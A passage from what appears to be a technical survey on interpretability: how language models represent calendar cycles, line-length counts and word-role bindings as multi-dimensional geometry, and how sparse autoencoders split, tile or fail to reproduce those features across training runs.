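These experiments show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they add by rotating it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts that to February. They inserted the part of the layer-18 activation that carries the result into a prompt for adding two numbers. The model then gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never named a month. Calculations that end in the same month but have different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. These sums would be the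 same point on a circle of months, so the model can't have been adding on that circle.

The model uses different circles for the addition. Feucht and colleagues could read the sum from layer 18 as positions on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. On the circle of period 10, for example, 14 shares a position with 4. Changing these positions also changed the answers about months, days and hours, although the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. A circle for months did not appear at the end of the prompt until layers 22–25, after the model had computed the sum. The calendar circle thus represents the input and later the answer, while the model calculates with other multi-dimensional features.

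### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces a longer calculation of this kind, which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide where to break a line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, which don't come with their lengths. It has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the usual width, and check whether the next word fits.

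The model represents the character count in several dimensions, although one direction is enough to decode it. After layer 1, a linear regression on the activations predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of its variance. Mathematicians call such a smooth curve, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a manifold. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

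Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions, the first of which is resolution. On a straight ray, the vectors for 150 counts would have to lie close together or grow very long, and the model's rescaling of activations would remove much of the difference in length. A curve can separate the vectors while keeping their lengths similar.

The second reason is that attention compares vectors by their dot products. If the count and the line width were single numbers, their dot product would be the two numbers multiplied together. A count of 45 would score 2,250 against a width of 50 and 3,600 against a width of 80, although the line is much nearer its end in the first case. Now suppose that the count and the width are angles $\theta_c$ and $\theta_w$ on a circle. If an attention head rotates the count by a fixed angle $\delta$, the dot product becomes

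$$\cos(\theta_c + \delta - \theta_w),$$

which is largest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount. The head can then detect the approaching end of a line of any width.

The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do this on the more complicated curves. Before a head transforms them, the best-matching vectors for count and width have a cosine of only about 0.25. Afterwards the cosine is close to 1, and the best match is a width slightly greater than the count. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Late in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

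The researchers first found this curve through the latents of a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers. Ten of its 10 million latents responded to the position in the line, each over a limited range. One fired at 35–55 characters and another at 45–65, and the ranges grew wider further along the line. About two were active at a time, and their strengths together traced the curve with slight kinks. This is called tiling, because the ranges cover the curve like overlapping tiles.

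The ten latents describe the count accurately, but using them to describe the calculation requires many interactions between latents for counts, widths and distances. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". Describing the calculation as a single rotation avoids it. The latents were also hard to label from examples, and their role became clear only on texts constructed to reveal it. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports the same problem in openly available models, where automatically written labels often missed that a latent helps with counting.

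### Why the curves bend

A circle for the months would need only two dimensions, but the shapes in real models usually occupy more. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest that the extra dimensions let linear operations read more properties. On a flat circle, a linear readout can pick out the winter months, which are neighbours, but not the months with 31 days, which alternate with shorter ones for much of the year. Adding coordinates that vary faster around the circle makes the second readout possible, and eleven dimensions are enough for any set of months to have its own readout.

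Modell and colleagues also relate the shape to distances between meanings. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They prove that if the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby values depends only on the squared distance between those values, through a smooth function $g$ that decreases at zero, then lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept, with the factor $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. For dates in an OpenAI embedding model, the two had a correlation of 0.97. Twentieth-century years in GPT-2 did not fit until the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when the model came out. The correlation was then 0.99. Recent years are therefore further apart on the curve, but the researchers chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so it needs a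 test on other data. The lengths also depend on the coordinates, since a linear change of coordinates can turn a circle of months into an ellipse, though the months keep their order.

Word statistics can produce such shapes without any calculation that needs them. As noted earlier, Karkada and colleagues found that the months form a circle in word vectors even after removing all sentences that contain two months. They trace the circle to a symmetry: how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, much as swapping two branches does for a tree. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves. If $\theta$ is a month's angle in the year, its vector is, apart from a constant factor,

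$$(a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos 2\theta,\; a_2\sin 2\theta,\; \ldots).$$

The first two coordinates form a circle and the others add ripples. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with time, the amplitudes are

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + (\pi\sigma n)^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the time, in half-years, over which it falls by a factor of about 2.7. For $\sigma = 1$, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first and the third about a third. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore looks like a circle, while a third dimension reveals the ripples.

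Calendar years don't repeat, so the same reasoning gives an open curve for them. It also explains why a linear probe can recover the date from a curved representation. The slowest wave rises across much of the range, and adding faster waves corrects the remaining error. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, deriving the form of the vectors for any finite symmetry group and for many continuous ones. It uses this result to reproduce a spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects found in language models.

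The counting curve needs another explanation, because no word stands for being 42 characters into a line. Gurnee and colleagues show that a limited number of dimensions can cause the same ripples. Suppose each count's vector should be similar to its neighbours' and orthogonal to all others. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but the best approximation in five or six makes some distant counts similar again. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelling the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve. Word statistics and the packing of many values into few dimensions can both produce ripples, so a rippled shape is not evidence for a particular origin.

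### How a sparse autoencoder divides a curve

An SAE can reconstruct a whole circle with four latents, one each for right, left, up and down. The sparsity penalty nevertheless favours more. Suppose there are $n$ evenly spaced latents and every point on a circle of radius one is an exact sum of the nearest two. Averaged over the circle, the total activation is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Each further latent reduces it by a smaller amount, but the reduction never reaches zero. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on such a circle, and the loss did fall gradually as more latents tiled the circle.

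Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | Number of latents | Which latents are active |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions the curve spans | The same group at every point |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few at each point, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many more | Overlapping groups that change along the curve |

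In the case of capture, the latents act as coordinate axes for the space that the curve spans. Bhalla and colleagues prove that this is possible when $k$ latents span the same $k$-dimensional space as the curve and the cosine between any two distinct dictionary directions is less than $1/(2k-1)$ in magnitude. If the SAE reconstructs the curve with a small error, an idealised decoder can then reconstruct it from those $k$ latents with an error of similar size. The limit on the cosine is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions.

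The theorem doesn't directly apply to real SAEs, because it assumes an idealised decoder whose activations can take any value, including negative ones. If activations can't be negative, at least three latents are needed to reach all sides of a circle around zero. Training may also favour a different solution even when capture is possible.

To see which outcome training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was a sum of points from four of the shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained Top-K SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number active from 3 to 25. The shapes shattered when few latents were active and became diluted when many were, with compact groups appearing in between. Small groups of latents reconstructed the shapes best with about four active latents, but the latents divided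 most clearly by shape with about 8–16. The second range fits the geometry better, since four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average.

For a real model, they used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and prompts about colours, temperatures, ages, days, years and other graded properties. They tested five types of SAE, adding latents one at a time to see how much of each shape they could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape spans, so none of the SAEs captured the shapes compactly. Some of the latents for years fired on years with the same final digit, and others tracked the decade. The strengths of several latents together gave the year, but no single latent corresponded to "year" as a whole. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a simpler example from the same project, in which a latent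 labelled as cold weather fires at one end of the temperature curve and one labelled as extreme heat fires at the other. Each label is correct but doesn't show that both latents belong to one scale.

Dilution may also explain why SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement between the directions in different dictionaries, but strong agreement between the latents' activations when they compared them only on points from one shape. Different sets of latents can therefore cover the same curve. Steering with a single latent that covers only part of a curve is also likely to be unreliable, because it pushes the activation in a straight line off the curve.

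### Putting the pieces back together

If a curve is spread over many latents, researchers need a way to find the ones that belong together. The cosine similarity that Engels and colleagues used can miss them. Latents that span a space compactly may be orthogonal, and latents for distant parts of a curve may also point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They record each latent as $s_i = 1$ when it is active and $-1$ when it is not, and fit the distribution

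$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct connection between latents $i$ and $j$ after taking the others into account. For example, if a third latent makes both more likely to fire, they can fire together often and still have a coupling of zero.

Latents that capture a curve together should have positive couplings, and those that shatter it should have negative ones. Diluted curves have both, so the method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign. In a small test on nine latents, the top three each for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three groups. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires when another does, worked about as well, but cosine similarity did not separate them. Applied to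 a full dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

Like co-occurrence counts, negative couplings alone can't distinguish a shattered curve, such as the circle of days, from a set of unordered, exclusive categories, such as birds and fish. Researchers also have to look at how many dimensions a group spans. A circle of days may need only a few, while $k$ exclusive categories at the corners of a simplex need $k-1$. Bhalla and colleagues check each group for a small number of dominant dimensions, but they call the whole procedure a workaround until new methods can look for curves directly.

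### Whether curves could fill a dictionary

Modell and colleagues suspect that much of the splitting of latents in larger dictionaries comes from tiling curves more finely. If so, a larger dictionary might add tiles instead of finding new features. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of inputs and contributes a loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ latents, so training minimises

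$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

An on-off feature needs only one latent. If all features were like this, the $N$ latents would go to the $N$ most common features, and doubling the dictionary would double the number found. On a curve, each additional latent can reduce the loss a little more. Suppose that the loss of every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and that frequencies fall with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same benefit for every feature, which gives

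$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. A single common curve can cause this problem. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and all the others were on-off, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

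Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime, because they know neither exponent. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, which is low enough to cause problems. To estimate $\alpha$, they sorted latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire. The frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of 0.5–0.7. However, their model sets this exponent to $1 + \alpha$, so the measured values would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to $\alpha$ because absorption and tiling change them.

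They consider a different result the strongest argument against the problem. When the points on a sphere also varied in strength, as features in real models do, adding latents stopped helping SAEs after about two per dimension. This is probably because a latent's cut-off is a flat boundary. On a circle of radius one, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 activates on points within 26 degrees of its direction. If a point is twice as far from the centre, the same latent activates on it up to 63 degrees away, so it no longer responds only to a narrow section of the circle.

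Real dictionaries also provide evidence against the extreme case. Tiles on the same curve should have nearly parallel directions, but only 10–100 latents in some Gemma Scope dictionaries had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined more closely, those neighbours never fired. The count of characters in a line used only ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million, even though it is relevant at almost every token of text with fixed line widths. Dilution makes curves harder to interpret, but it doesn't seem to use up most of the dictionary. It is uncertain whether this holds for curves with ripples, because Michaud and colleagues did not test curves that wind through many dimensions.

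### Linear in more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a single line and that an activation is a sum of a few features. They dispute only the first, since a term in the sum can lie in a plane, as a circle does. The operations on these curves are often linear too, including the rotations that compare positions in a line of text and the final decision to break the line. The calendar circles and the counting curve are therefore strong evidence that not every feature is one-dimensional, but not evidence against linear representation in this broader sense.

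Even in this sense, a list of planes would be an incomplete description, because it omits which points in each plane have a meaning. In the example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22). Its direction is halfway between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is less than a quarter as far from the origin as the days are. This helps explain why steering in a straight line between days gives less natural outputs than following the curve.

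The same geometry represents exclusion in a way that separate latents don't. The plane holds one angle at a time, and the sum of Monday and Thursday points in the same direction as the sum of Tuesday and Wednesday, so the plane can't record that two particular days are both present. A circle suits a quantity with a single value, but it doesn't help with birds and fish, which have no natural order around it.

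The second claim, that activations are sums, is harder to assess from this work. Bhalla and colleagues assume that the contributions of different curves add together, and they build their artificial data that way, but they say they don't claim that real networks satisfy this assumption. Engels and colleagues test whether each feature needs several dimensions, but not whether features combine by addition.

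## How words are bound to sentence roles

If an activation were the sum of its features, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same activation, because both sentences contain a dog, a man and biting. Adding features for the roles doesn't help, since both sentences also have a subject and an object. The model has to represent whether the dog or the man is the subject. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that it also affects arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and computer code, where the order of a function's inputs matters.

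### Multiplying words by roles

In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product representation. Each word has a vector $f$ and each role a vector $r$. Multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a matrix, and the sum of these matrices represents the sentence:

$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}.$$

Let "dog" be (5, 5) and "man" (5, −5), and let the subject role be (0.8, 0.6) and the object role (−0.6, 0.8). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. "Dog bites man" is then

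$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 4 \\ 3 & -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 7 \\ 7 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and "man bites dog" is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -4 & -3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 4 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 7 \\ -7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The word vectors alone add up to (10, 0) for both sentences, but the matrices differ. Multiplying a matrix by a role vector recovers the word in that role. For "dog bites man", the subject vector gives $(1 \times 0.8 + 7 \times 0.6,\ 7 \times 0.8 - 1 \times 0.6) = (5, 5)$, which is "dog", and the object vector gives (5, −5), which is "man". For "man bites dog", the subject vector gives "man".

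This works because the two role vectors have length one and are at right angles. If they are neither parallel nor at right angles, each role needs a separate readout vector, as in the example with "cat" and "happy".

A model's activation $h$ is a list of numbers, often with fewer entries than the matrix $T$. Researchers therefore add a linear map $W$ and an offset $b$, so that $h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(T) + b$, where vec writes the matrix out as a list. In effect, each role then has its own matrix, which moves a word's vector to a different part of the space. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, compare this to writing words into slots that a later layer can read separately.

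### One latent for each pairing

An SAE can only add up directions, so to reconstruct such activations it needs one latent for "dog as subject", another for "dog as object", and so on. With 1,000 words and 5 roles, this takes 5,000 latents, although 1,000 word vectors and 5 role vectors determine all their directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call the repeated directions for one concept "echo" features.

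Nothing in the dictionary indicates that "dog as subject" and "dog as object" share a word, and the angle between them may not either. Before the linear map, the cosine between two pairings is the cosine between their words times the cosine between their roles. If subject and object are at right angles, "dog as subject" has a cosine of zero with "dog as object", just as it does with "carburettor as object". Grouping latents by cosine similarity would instead put "dog as subject" with "cat as subject".

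Two practical problems follow, according to Wattenberg and Viégas. A pairing can be too rare for an SAE to learn, even if both its parts are common. Steering can also leave some of the targeted content in place. Suppose a layer copies information about the previous word into the current activation, using a matrix that changes the information's direction. Toxic content then has one direction if it comes from the current word and another if it comes from the previous one. A readout fitted to one direction could miss the other, and subtracting one would leave the other in place. This example is hypothetical, but it would explain why the best vector for detecting a property is sometimes a poor one for steering.

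*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) changes the decoder so that latents can combine by multiplication. The decoder still adds a direction for each active latent, but it also adds one for each pair of active latents, scaled by the product of their activations, and does the same for triples. For example, the latents for "star" and "coffee" together can add a direction for Starbucks that neither adds alone. In four models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B, this change raised the F1 scores of classifiers that used the latents by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error.

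Products of latents only partly solve the binding problem. If one activation represents the whole sentence, the latents for "dog", "man", "subject" and "object" are all active, so all four products of a word and a role are active too, whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. The products help only when the activation represents a single word, so that "dog" and "subject" are active without "man" and "object".

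### Fitting roles to sentences

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real activations have this structure and whether it can account for SAE features. They used 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations as subject or object and 5 verbs. They studied three language models, using the final-layer activation at the full stop, and three embedding models, which are trained to turn a text into a single vector. For each model, they fitted word vectors, role vectors and a linear map to 80% of the sentences.

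Zhang and McCoy then compared three kinds of SAE. The Top-K SAEs learned without labels. The supervised SAEs had 159 latents, one for each pairing of a word and a role, and an extra training objective that matched each latent to its pairing. For the third kind, they calculated the encoder from the fitted role structure instead of training it. They measured feature quality as the probability that a latent is more active on a random sentence that contains its pairing than on a random sentence that doesn't, so 50% is chance. They scored each Top-K latent on the pairing it had matched best in the training sentences.

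| Model | Fit of role structure ($R^2$) | Top-K SAE: $R^2$, quality | Supervised SAE: $R^2$, quality | Calculated SAE: $R^2$, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.94 | 0.98, 73% | 0.97, 100% | 0.93, 100% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.99, 93% | 0.99, 97% | 0.97, 100% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.98, 81% | 0.96, 99% | 0.92, 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.97, 94% | 1.00, 100% | 0.99, 95% |
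| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.98, 94% | 0.99, 100% | 0.98, 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.99, 98% | 0.99, 99% | 0.98, 100% |

The feature quality of the calculated SAEs is the strongest result here, since it shows that the fitted structure contains a good detector for nearly every pairing. Their reconstruction scores are weaker evidence. For Qwen3-8B, the calculated SAE reaches 0.99, although the role structure behind it reaches only 0.71. The SAE can score higher because nothing limits how many of its latents are active or how strongly. Apart from the cut-off at zero, it projects each activation onto a space of at most 159 dimensions, and sentences this similar vary little outside such a space.

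The Top-K scores may also overstate how good those SAEs are. Feature quality is an average over latents, so it doesn't show whether a dictionary covers all the pairings. For the three language models, the chosen Top-K SAEs had 64 or 128 active latents per sentence, although only three words vary, so they had not found the simple dictionary with one latent per pairing.

### Do pairings share their parts?

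Zhang and McCoy gave each of the 82 words a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, and each role a vector of four. These are enough numbers for the fitted structure to give every word-role pairing its own arbitrary direction, so the fit tests only whether the subject, verb and object each contribute separately to the activation. An ordinary list of features would also predict separate contributions. A good fit therefore does not show that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" have anything in common.

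Leaving some noun-role pairings out of the fit is a better test. Zhang and McCoy removed seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role, fitted the structure to the three embedding models' vectors for the remaining sentences, and predicted the vectors of sentences with the missing pairings. The average $R^2$ was 0.95, compared with 0.97 for new sentences with familiar pairings. This suggests that a noun's contribution in one role largely determines its contribution in the other. But they report no baseline for a structure without shared parts, which would still predict the rest of each sentence correctly.

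McCoy and colleagues provide such a baseline. If words and roles have no systematic connection, placing three words in three unfamiliar pairings is guesswork, and all three will be right one time in six. In all seven language models they studied, the fitted structure reconstructed lists and simple sentences substantially better than guessing would. In GPT-OSS-20B, it also substantially beat guessing on five of six tasks in logic, code and language, but not on arithmetic. The method failed, as it should, on artificial models built without shared parts.

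Further evidence comes from the model trained on records of Othello games. Linear readouts of its board need 192 vectors, one for each of three possible contents on each of 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaces them with a vector for each square, a vector for each kind of content, and a map that combines them. This reached the same 99% accuracy with 58% of the parameters. An ordinary compression of the 192 vectors to the same size reached only 85%, so keeping the accuracy at that size depends on separating squares from contents. The paper doesn't claim that the model stores the board in this form.

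All these tests use pairings of words and roles that the models could have seen in training. McCoy and colleagues note that neural networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a new position, for example when "hedgehog" has appeared only as a subject in the training data. A model's vectors might therefore be regular only for pairings it has learned.

### Moving a word to another role

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the language models use these contributions. Their prompts state that the actor will see the student, then break off after "the student will be seen by the", where the model should answer "actor". Copying in an activation from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" can change the answer to "linguist", if the activation comes from a layer and token that carry the subject. Zhang and McCoy compared this with a second method, in which they calculated the difference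 between "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject" and added it to the original activation. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the two methods correlated above 0.999 in all three models.

McCoy and colleagues changed the roles of words as well as the words themselves. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the contribution of "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its contribution as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS-20B then put the sentence into the present tense as if "polite" described the economists. Edits that moved adjectives worked 98% of the time, and edits that moved whole prepositional phrases worked 89% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit in six tasks was 90%.

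Editing the activations at a word was usually enough to change that word. Moving a word to another role worked much less well without also editing the activations at later tokens. The sentence's structure is therefore spread over several activations, whereas SAEs usually decompose one activation at a time.

### Word order or who did what

In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word and always the one who acts, so the fitted role could stand for a position, a grammatical role or the doer of the action. Passive sentences separate the subject from the doer. In "the man was bitten by the dog", the man is the subject but the dog does the biting.

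McCoy and colleagues compared some of these possibilities on sentences with varied grammar. At the full stop, roles defined by counting words from both ends of the sentence fitted all seven models better than grammatical roles did, so the activation there mainly represents word order. When GPT-OSS-20B had to transform sentences, such as into passives or questions, grammatical roles fitted best. Edits based on grammatical roles also worked, while those based only on word order mostly failed.

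Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, reached a more negative conclusion for BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They compared whole-sentence activations by cosine similarity. The activations for "the lawyer saved the author" were closer to those for "the author saved the lawyer", which has the same grammar, than to those for "the author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. People's similarity judgements did reflect who did what.

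High similarity doesn't rule out binding, though. If the vectors for the subject and object roles have a cosine of 0.9, and the two word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, swapping the words gives a sentence vector whose cosine with the original is also 0.9. Suitable readout vectors can still recover exactly which word fills each role. Denning and colleagues' other results are harder to explain this way, because they found little information about who did what in any subset of the activations' coordinates. Some attention heads did carry it reliably, so these models can extract the information even if it has little influence on the activation as a whole.

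### Still a sum of directions

Arguably, none of this contradicts the linear representation hypothesis. After the linear map, each pairing of a word and a role is a direction, and the sentence is represented by their sum. Even the strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, could still be true if "dog as subject" counts as a feature. The model may also have room for enough directions, since Guha's rough estimate of 40 million for Llama 2 7B would cover 100,000 words in 400 roles each.

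The reply is correct, and Zhang and McCoy themselves treat tensor products as an extension of the linear hypothesis. But accepting it means dropping the assumption that features are independent entries in a list. If features were independent, a model would have to learn every pairing separately, and the parts of one pairing would not help to predict another. The tests with missing pairings suggest that the parts do help. So an SAE could reconstruct every sentence perfectly and still leave out the rule that generates its latents.

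Models may also bind words without combining them in one activation. Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence that two tokens that belong together can share a tag, a vector that matters only because both tokens have it. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests for such tags by swapping them and checking whether the model gives the other pair's answer. A tag could differ from text to text, so a latent for it might have no sensible label. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds that a single token's activation can hold information about several entities, but the model can't always use it in later computations.

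It is unknown how well tensor products describe ordinary text. The experiments on language models used lists, formulas, code and sentences built from templates, and the researchers chose the possible roles in advance. Ordinary text also has pronouns, idioms, unstated subjects and words whose role is unclear. McCoy and colleagues expect it to mix systematic structure with looser statistical patterns, and leave studying that mixture to future work. In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas proposed a direct test for SAEs trained on ordinary text, which is to look for a single matrix that turns the latents for many words in one role into the latents for the same words in another. None of the later studies described here ran this test.

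## Whether dictionaries contain fixed units, and what their arrangement carries

Researchers who hope to list all of a model's features assume that there is one correct list. SAEs trained at different sizes or from different random weights should then converge on it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the entries of such a list canonical units. The list must be unique and complete, and no entry may be made up of smaller ones.

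### Larger dictionaries add latents and combine old ones

To test whether small dictionaries are complete, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Insertion tended to reduce the error when the new latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE.

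By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent fired, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the second-smallest SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

Most of the remaining latents resembled old ones, but some were close to several old latents at once, as a new entry for "blue square" would be close to old entries for "blue" and "square". To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on 49,152 directions from the first, treating them as activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them per direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting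 with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

One would expect absorption to produce the capital E. But the parts account for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" contains more than its listed parts. There is also no particular reason to think the entries of the meta-SAE are indivisible. They resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, and a still smaller dictionary might divide the directions differently.

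### Same data, different starting weights

Testing whether the list is unique is easier, because it only requires training more than once. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same texts in the same order for all nine and varied only the random seed that set the starting weights. An algorithm then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

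Between two of these SAEs, only 42% of latents met this standard, and about 35% appeared in just one of the nine. For SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% met it. Larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones. Many of the unmatched latents had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single SAE misses properties that another would find.

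In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent's direction reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, higher than in the Pythia comparison, perhaps because the dictionaries had only 16,384 latents and the encoder vectors did not have to match. The table gives results for several kinds of SAE.

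| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Top-K | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Top-K | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

The unstable latents in the Top-K SAEs had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also fired less than half as often, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Longer training still left about 8% of latents unstable.

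Yet the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was recoverable, but there were many ways to divide it among latents. It is less clear that this explains the result for GPT-2, because the unstable latents there effectively span about 60% of the dimensions, which is too many to call a small shared region.

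A latent that reappears across training runs isn't necessarily part of the model, because a training objective can produce the same distortion, such as absorption, in every run. But when SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of latents reappeared, so the stable latents in the trained model do reflect something it learned. Automatic labels still scored well on the random network, which makes a convincing label weaker evidence than reappearance.

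### One latent for every ray

Researchers can train several SAEs and keep the latents that reappear, but they still have to choose a dictionary size. Dorrell shows that the usual objective doesn't provide one. As in the earlier example of the activation (3, 4), one latent that points at an activation incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two general ones. This holds for any activation, because the length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths. With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has a separate latent for every input. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie in exactly the same direction from the SAE's offset.

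The penalty determines where this process stops. Suppose the dictionary leaves an error $r$ on some input, and each unit of activation costs $2\lambda$. A new latent that points along $r$ and has activation $s$ changes the cost of that input from $\lVert r\rVert^2$ to

$$(\lVert r\rVert - s)^2 + 2\lambda s.$$

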